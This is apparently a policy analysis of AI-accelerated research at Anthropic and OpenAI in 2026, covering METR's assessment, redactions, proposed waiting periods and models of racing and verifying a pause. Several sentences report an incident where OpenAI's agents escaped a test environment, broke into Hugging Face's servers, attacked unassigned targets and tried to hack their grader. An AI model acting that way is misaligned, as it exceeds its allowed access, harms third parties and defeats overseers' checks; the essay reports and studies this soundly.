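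The third premise, that rivals can see a build-up in time to answer it, is the most doubtful. Compute stocks would give rivals enough warning only if a company needed a larger stock before it could gain a large software lead. Even when experiments are the bottleneck, a company can run more of them by using chips that had been serving customers, and outsiders can't see how it divides its chips. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without anyone outside knowing. Rivals would have to rely on whatever the companies published about the speed of their research, or wait for the next release. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, cooperation that could survive a given delay in detecting a build-up may break down once capability work goes twice as fast.

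## What outsiders could see of faster research inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as they had before, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. A rival watching Anthropic's data centres would therefore have missed the acceleration. METR published its estimate on November 5, about a year after the acceleration began.

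### What METR found at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

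The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared growth in scores since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times | 1.5–2.8 |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | – | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | – |
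| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times | 1.3–3 |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. So if the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the earlier rate without the extra help from AI. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration started. AI could not yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, but researchers told METR about "signs of life".

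These estimates cover well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely they track ability at less clearly defined work. The tests also have few questions left that the best models get wrong, which makes further improvement harder to detect. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with publicly available models.

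Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Suppose that half of all progress used to come from more training compute and half from better software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling total progress from 1 unit to 2 requires software to contribute 1.5 units instead of 0.5, which is three times as much. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If their labour and their experiments matter equally, tripling software progress without extra experiments takes 3² = 9 times as much labour.

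Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times, which she raises to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about 12. The calculation assumes that extra thinking can partly replace experiments, which economists dispute. But if it is roughly right, Anthropic gained the equivalent of a much larger research staff without the hiring or construction that would normally reveal one.

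### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of what might slow research down, and forecasts. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and which conclusions depended on the removed material.

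The public can therefore see the index scores behind the 1.9 figure, but not METR's main reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. The redactions make it particularly hard to judge whether the pace will keep rising. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) highlights METR's conclusion that it had found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and regrets that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis.

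An earlier METR review shows how reviewers' access can conflict with openness to readers. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it redacted nothing. METR knew far more in November, but readers learned a much smaller share of it.

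Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Knowing that split would have been especially useful to rivals trying to judge whether Anthropic was racing, because satellite images can't show it. It would probably have been less useful to them for building better models than the redacted estimates of algorithmic progress.

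METR depends on the companies' goodwill, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

### When Anthropic crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

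In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

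METR therefore judged that the August report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. The public learned this on November 5, almost four months after July 15.

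METR had also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary counted a missing answer as a negative one.

In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current models. Four days earlier, Cotra had concluded from METR's findings that the company had already met the threshold.

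The disagreement is partly about the word "expect", since a company can meet the threshold on a forecast alone. A rival would still want to know whether the company had observed a doubling or only forecast one, because a forecast leaves time to respond, while after an observed doubling the company may already have months of extra progress.

### What OpenAI reported about itself

OpenAI published more about its daily research than Anthropic did, but its figures measure something different. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

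A follow-up on November 18 gave success rates for tasks that OpenAI's researchers had handed to agents. In October the agents completed without help 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. OpenAI called the results a "jagged frontier" because they varied so much by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models.

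Doubling the success rate can more than double the time saved, because researchers have to check the agents' failures too. For example, a researcher who delegates 100 three-hour tasks and takes half an hour to check each result spends 50 hours checking, no matter how many tasks succeed.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 | 46 |
| Work saved | 69 hours | 138 hours |
| Time spent checking | 50 hours | 50 hours |
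| Net saving | 19 hours | 88 hours |

The net saving rises more than fourfold, though the checking time is invented and quicker checks would make the rise smaller. The comparison also assumes that the tasks were equally hard in both months. Researchers may delegate harder work as agents improve, and the success rate would then understate the agents' progress.

OpenAI also reported that its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this measures how long the agents run, not what they discover. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of research activity.

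A rival can't tell from any of this whether OpenAI or Anthropic is speeding up more. METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, while OpenAI's most detailed figures describe the work that goes into improving its models. If an agent completes 46 percent of delegated tasks, research could be 1.2 times as fast as before or twice as fast, depending on how much those tasks had been slowing researchers down.

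### The gap between public and private models

Outsiders who test only released models can miss an acceleration in research because of the gap between those models and the ones used internally. *Anthropic Risk Report* (August 2026) referred to two internal models, Agent Model 1 and Agent Model 2. Customers and competitors could not measure what those models added to Anthropic's research.

Adding the recent internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz. He thinks they also make it untenable to argue, as someone looking only at public models could, that Anthropic made one large jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace.

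The size of the speedup surprised even well-informed forecasters. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks he and others should have paid more attention to what people inside the companies were saying.

In November 2025, about a month after the acceleration began, Anthropic published a survey in which the median heavy user of its AI tools reported doing research about twice as fast. In a LessWrong discussion started by wunan, one reader replied, "I basically just don't believe it." The doubt was reasonable, because METR had found in an earlier study that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Research had in fact sped up, but nobody outside could tell whether the survey answers reflected that or just enthusiasm.

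### How late each signal arrives

Rivals have other ways to learn about one another's research. Nobody has measured how quickly these work, so the lags below are rough estimates based on the cases in this and earlier sections.

| Signal | Likely lag | Why a rival might not act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Rumours and staff remarks | Days to 1 month | They are hard to distinguish from boasting |
| Hiring a competitor's staff | 1–3 months | A recruit knows only part of the work and can't legally take trade secrets |
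| A company's reports on its own research | 1–4 months | The company chooses what to measure and publish |
| A new model | 1–6 months | The company may be keeping a better one |
| A published paper | 6 months or more, if ever | Leading companies can withhold their most valuable methods |
| A trend across several releases | About 12 months | One unusually good model can look like a faster pace |

Rumours can spread fast enough to affect what competitors do, as OpenAI's quick start on the Navier–Stokes problem showed. But a rumour of success usually gives a company a reason to hurry, and a rumour that a competitor has slowed down is unlikely to be as persuasive.

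The estimate for new models starts at one month because GPT-6 Astra came out about a month after OpenAI disclosed its concerns about it. A company will take longer if it needs more time for safety work or wants to hide its lead. The estimate for hiring includes time for companies to recruit people and for those people to change jobs.

The earliest signals are therefore the least reliable, and a rival that waits for better ones may respond too late. If the rival's algorithms improve 2.55-fold a year and an otherwise equal company doubles that exponential rate, to about 6.5-fold a year, the company's lead in effective compute is about 1.26-fold after three months and 2.55-fold after twelve. A rival that waits for a clear trend across several releases would face the larger lead.

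### The dispute over the OpenAI dismissals

Contact with outside evaluators can shorten these delays, but it became the subject of a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026, after the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

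The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

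Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI responded on October 9 that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

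OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers shared, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company can have a legitimate reason to punish a leak, even one to a safety organisation, but it can also use confidentiality rules to control what an evaluator learns. METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, which is some evidence that OpenAI was not trying to keep the whole matter quiet.

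The dismissals could make other employees more cautious, whatever the reason for them. The researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the case had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. An evaluator depends on staff to explain what the data mean and point out what is missing. If employees are unsure which conversations could get them fired, they may answer an evaluator's questions but volunteer nothing more.

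### Why reassuring evidence is hard to share

To be confident that Anthropic is holding back, a rival would want to know how fast its private models are improving, how much compute it gives to capabilities, and what might suddenly speed up its research. Much of that information would also help the rival catch up. Competitors who learn about a bottleneck know which problem to work on, and those who see evidence that one method works can avoid testing others that don't.

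Anthropic's reason for the redactions is therefore plausible, on safety as well as commercial grounds, since publishing the details could make everyone go faster. But withholding them could also make rivals speed up. METR would not be surprised by an acceleration of 1.3 times or 3 times. Over six months, that is about eight months of progress at the old pace or eighteen. A cautious rival may plan for eighteen and speed up in response to a lead that doesn't exist.

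An evaluator can reduce this problem by reviewing the evidence confidentially and publishing only a conclusion. Rivals then have to trust the evaluator and trust that it had enough access. Anthropic invited METR in and could change the scope of METR's work, which is one argument for the proposals to legally require evaluators inside companies.

The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. Legislators could then study the redacted evidence without giving it to competitors, as long as nobody leaked it. OpenAI and Google would still have to use METR's public estimate to decide how fast to go.

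## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison. The signers included Amodei, his Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence.

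In the open letter that Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, frontier lab employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development later. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

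Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because Washington had already intervened. Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government could therefore hold back one company's model, but it had no way to slow all the companies together, which is what a company needs if it fears that its rivals won't stop.

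### Why Amodei called for a slowdown

On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or attack computers, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, and researchers can learn from them.

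Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had assigned to them and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no calculation to support this judgement.

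Senior people at OpenAI had reached similar conclusions. Axios reported in July that Altman had discussed the "need" to slow down. Pachocki wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If the companies are in an assurance game, such statements could help, but they are easy to make.

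Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

### What the proposed law would do

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The table compares the main measures with the three gaps in the restraint argument: hidden software progress, slow detection and the fear that rivals won't stop.

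| Measure | Gap it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Hidden software progress | The company writes the assessment |
| Outside testing and audits | Hidden software progress | Tests of one model don't show how fast the next is improving |
| Embedded evaluators | Slow detection | Rivals benefit only if evaluators can tell them about a breach |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Fear that rivals won't stop | Foreign companies don't have to wait |
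| Government power to block risky training | Fear that rivals won't stop | Officials have to know about the training in time |

Embedded evaluators would work inside a company continuously, with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic's own reports run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) points out that Amodei conceded "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

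Continuous access could also have let the public learn sooner of METR's findings of an acceleration at Anthropic, but it would not by itself prevent redactions. If an evaluator learns of a breach on the first day but can't publish it for four months, rivals still face an observation lag of four months.

### How much a waiting period slows research

Amodei calls the wait a "control rod", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. If a company improves its models steadily but has to wait 60 days before using each one for research, its research will always rely on a model that is 60 days old. If newer models double the speed of research every 60 days, the company works at half the speed it could reach with its newest model. If they double it only once a year, the company loses 11 percent of that speed.

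| Time for newer models to double research speed | Speed lost with a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 11% | 16% |
| 60 days | 15% | 50% | 65% |
| 30 days | 28% | 75% | 88% |

The wait therefore slows research more as self-improvement gets faster, as Amodei wants, but it doesn't stop research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays were short because research continued with the best AI model already in use, which was only slightly weaker than the one being held back. By this estimate, the proposed law would provide much less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September.

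Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the September proposal to slowing to 50 km/h. After reading the November essay, he revised the slower speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He assumed, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of full self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Even if all research stopped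 during each 14-day wait, six waits would add only 84 days.

### How a company could obey the wait and still gain

If a company finishes training a much stronger model on March 1 but has to wait until April 30 to use it for capability research, it can still gain from the model in several ways without breaking the rule.

In February the company may have used unfinished versions of the model for research, because the clock starts only when training ends. In March it puts the finished model to work on safety. The model builds a better program for catching cheating during training, which also makes the next model's training more effective. The model also answers thousands of test questions for a safety evaluation, and the company saves the answers. Meanwhile the older model keeps designing experiments, and the company gives it chips that had been serving customers. On May 1 the company adds the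 saved answers to its training data and sets the new model to work on two months of results.

The company could also avoid the wait altogether. Suppose the law covers only a "much stronger" model. Four models that each make research 19 percent faster than the last would together double its speed, and perhaps none of them would trigger the rule. Anthropic's promise is stricter on this point because it covers every model that advances the frontier.

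| How the company gains | What an evaluator would need to see |
|---|---|
| It uses a model before training officially ends | When the company saved each version of the model and who used it |
| Its safety research also improves capabilities | The code and results, and which teams later used them |
| It trains on answers saved during the wait | Where the next model's training data came from |
| It gives the older model more chips | How the company divides its chips from week to week |
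| It takes several small steps instead of a large one | Test scores for every internal model, in order |

Most of this information exists in ordinary company records, so an evaluator with an employee's access could find it. Judging it is harder, because using a new model for safety research is one of the best uses of a waiting period, and an evaluator would have to decide when work still called safety research had become capability research. Evaluators would also need permission to examine how the company divides its chips, a subject Anthropic dropped from METR's assessment.

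How quickly an evaluator reports also matters. If it reports every three months, a company could break a 60-day wait and get the full benefit before its rivals found out.

### Anthropic's delay to its next model

Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Parekh says the delay is at least six weeks.

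A six-week delay sets Anthropic back if it would otherwise have been ready to start. But researchers can use the time to improve the training run, and the company can use the chips for other research in the meantime. If algorithmic efficiency rises 2.55-fold a year, a run that starts six weeks later can use methods that are about 11 percent more efficient. Outsiders also can't tell when Anthropic would have started without the delay.

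Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the November announcement. Investors apparently did not expect the two delays to cost the company much, although other news may have affected the price.

Neither delay makes it easier for rivals to see Anthropic's software progress, and neither binds them. Amodei justifies acting alone by what he calls the "race to the top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the rest. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he writes that those companies then take more interest in it. A practice that requires little sacrifice could plausibly spread this way, but recruits would have to care a great deal about a waiting period for a rival to give up two months of faster research. Amodei also admits that the strategy works best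 for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

### How much of the race is a contest to win

Gan estimates what makes companies race as fast as they do, which affects how much one company can achieve by holding back. In his model, three companies go through a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

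When each company chooses for itself, it puts half its compute into capability research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the research share at the level best for all three companies together, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 4.1 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgements that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they are illustrations rather than measurements.

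The common rule is much stricter than the word "pacing" suggests. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months and quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research, so halving the research share delays the end of the takeoff by only about four months. His formula implies that stretching the takeoff to 69 months would require cutting capability research from 50 percent of compute to about 0.06 percent, which is close to a pause.

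Impatience, the hazard externality and the contest to arrive first all push companies to go faster than this. Gan compares them by how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a company accepts the delay. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over the whole period.

1. Companies that act together and discount the future at 0.25 percent a month accept another month if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percent (0.0025).
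2. A company that acts alone counts only a third of the danger it adds, so it needs a reduction three times as large, or 0.75 percent.
3. At the racing speed, another month would lower cumulative hazard by 8.3 percent, and the companies still don't take it. The contest has to explain the remaining 7.55 points.

Gan set the strength of the contest to whatever value made the companies in his model spend half their compute on capability research, so its apparently overwhelming importance may partly reflect other reasons for racing. If real companies raced because they thought the danger was small, this method would attribute their racing to a desire to win.

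The contest's share also depends on which factor the calculation removes first. A company that ignores two thirds of the danger gives every benefit of speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger. Removing this hazard externality first therefore also weakens the contest, so the contest explains less. The table shows what share of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule the contest explains. The middle column follows from the other two.

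| Risk of catastrophe at full speed | Contest removed first | Contest removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Over 90% | Under 40% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | About 19% | 44% |

By either average, a policy that addressed only one of the two causes would leave much of the problem unsolved, whereas a common rule addresses both. Restraint by one company does much less, because its rivals slow down only partly in response. Anthropic's 14-day wait is far milder than the restraint in Gan's calculation, so its direct effect on rivals is probably small.

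Gan finds one other arrangement that slows companies to the coordinated pace. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its own research added. In practice, companies would publish late and withhold some discoveries, and foreign rivals would read whatever was published.

### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The company signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

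Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the four layers of controls that each company agreed to:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
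4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and, according to Gan, sets no penalties, though its signers called it "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force, but Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, described the vice president as preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

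The accord could reveal faults that a company had missed or ignored. It does little to speed up detection, because a report to a company's own board doesn't tell rivals whether the company is racing. It also sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model it doesn't slow the race, since every company gains as much from speeding up as before.

Audits could still make companies do more safety work. Gan calculates that if every company raised safety research from 5 percent of its compute to 25 percent while racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. The chance would remain about 13 times as high as under the common rule.

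### Whether an American slowdown would be long enough

The AI Futures Project welcomed Amodei's November essay as a step in the right direction but thinks a slowdown in the United States alone would be too short. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

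Amodei replies that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills meant to restrain China's AI industry, which could lengthen the American lead. The evidence on the size of that lead is mixed. A 126-day delay would exceed the 93-day lead that American companies held on public tests in December, but would use up only about half of an eight-month lead.

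Lifland and Amodei disagree more about how much time safety research needs than about the value of time. In Gan's model, each extra month of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 8 percent. The 37 days gained from a 14-day wait would cut it by about 10 percent, the 126 days from a 60-day wait by 30 percent, and two years by 87 percent. These estimates don't count the extra months of exposure to dangerous models. Even a short delay is worth having if safety research is that productive, but none of these delays is long enough if the hardest problems take decades.

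### Who would benefit from the rules

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself, often by hindering new competitors. Anthropic can afford to host a team of evaluators far more easily than a small company, and tighter controls on China would hold back some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

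Other parts of the plan make the charge less convincing. A company seeking protection would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and wants companies that follow the rules to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, agrees with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

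The waiting period would also slow the leader most. A company catching up doesn't train models that advance the frontier, so it might never have to wait, and it would gain on the leader while the leader waited. Congress could reduce the burden on small companies by applying the law only to developers of the most capable models.

### Why the companies can't simply agree

A pact to hold back better models could break American antitrust law, and concern for safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the engineers' ban on competitive bidding was illegal, even though they argued that such bidding would lead to dangerous buildings.

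Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The companies can lobby together for a law, and each can lawfully slow down on its own, as Anthropic has.

Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, which would let the companies agree to wait. A law that imposed the same wait on every American company would make such an agreement unnecessary. Either way, someone would have to check that the companies waited.

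## Verifying restraint while computing power keeps growing

An American law could use courts and fines to make American companies pause, and a Chinese law could bind Chinese companies, but neither country would have much reason to trust the other's enforcement. A pause that covers both countries therefore requires each to be able to check that the other is complying. A pause in research would not stop the construction of data centres already under way, so a country that broke the agreement in its third year would have far more chips for a secret project than in its first.

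Gan (2026) concludes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that the time a country has to notice a breach and respond therefore gets shorter every month, even while both sides comply.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

In Gan's main example, one country is six months ahead of the other. Both stop developing more capable models but continue safety research and keep adding chips. If the follower secretly restarts, it advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from what the leader has already done. It has less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes, so it takes 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped.

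As in Gan's model of racing companies, compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of compute. After a year of the pause, the follower therefore has four times the chips and can do its own research twice as fast. A secret project that starts then catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.7. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same during the pause, so nobody comparing the models would notice that the leader's position had become less secure.

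The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. If the leader can restart at once, an inspection that takes ten months to expose a breach is soon enough for a breach that starts when the pause does, but too late for one that starts a year into it.

### How much monitoring is worth buying

Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating and cheap enough that both countries still prefer the agreement to a race. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and its rival doesn't find out in time. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts and both get 1. Cheating stops being better than pausing once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 percent, because the cheater's expected payoff is then 3.2 − 0.32 × 2.2, or about 2.5.

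If monitoring would expose a breach *m* times a month on average, and the window is *w* months long, then

chance of exposure in time = 1 − exp(−*mw*)

Setting this to 32 percent gives a minimum *m* of 0.383/*w*. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. The table shows this calculation for two of the dates in Gan's results.

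| | 12 months into the pause | 24 months into the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Response window | 8.61 months | 5.74 months |
| Least monitoring that deters cheating | 0.383/8.61 = 0.0445 | 0.383/5.74 = 0.0667 |
| Most monitoring worth paying for | 0.0556 | 0.0556 |
| Payoff from pausing, after the cost of monitoring | 2.5 − 1.20 = 1.30 | 2.5 − 1.80 = 0.70 |
| Payoff from racing | 1 | 1 |
| Can the pause continue? | Yes | No |

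Once the pause has lasted 18.9 months and the window has shrunk to 6.89 months, any monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause more than three times that long, from 2035 to 2040.

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the date of 18.9 months is not a forecast. Halving that cost extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it means that no agreement can start. If the leader needs two months to restart, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and can verify it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The assumed growth in compute, fourfold a year, is faster than the 2.5-fold that Epoch AI estimates for the world, so the real window would probably shrink more slowly.

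When countries have similar numbers of chips, there is less time to respond to cheating. A follower that was six months behind but had as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months at the start. An American lead in chips therefore makes cheating easier to respond to. It may also give China more reason to cheat, because a country that expects to do badly in a race gains less from an agreement that preserves its position.

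The example looks fragile for two reasons. First, a 32 percent chance of exposure is enough to deter a country that weighs its payoffs as the model assumes, but a country that cheats anyway has a 68 percent chance of getting away with it. Raising the chance of exposure to 90 percent would take six times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for even on the first day. Second, the threat to restart must be believable. When Gan uses the scenario's own estimate that a race brings an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach. Safety research makes a race less deadly after about six months, and the agreement then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

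The direction of the effect is more reliable than any of these dates. Fudenberg and Koh found that cooperation can survive only if the delay in observing the other side stays below a limit. Here, that limit keeps falling as long as both sides keep adding chips.

### What inspectors could check in 2026

In practice, inspectors would need to check at least four things, and the methods for checking some are much more developed than for others. Gan, however, treats monitoring as a single quantity with a single price.

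| What to check | Method | Readiness in 2026 | How a country might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Factory records, declarations, site inspections, satellite images | Good for new chips and large sites, poor for small ones | Keep older chips in small, undeclared buildings |
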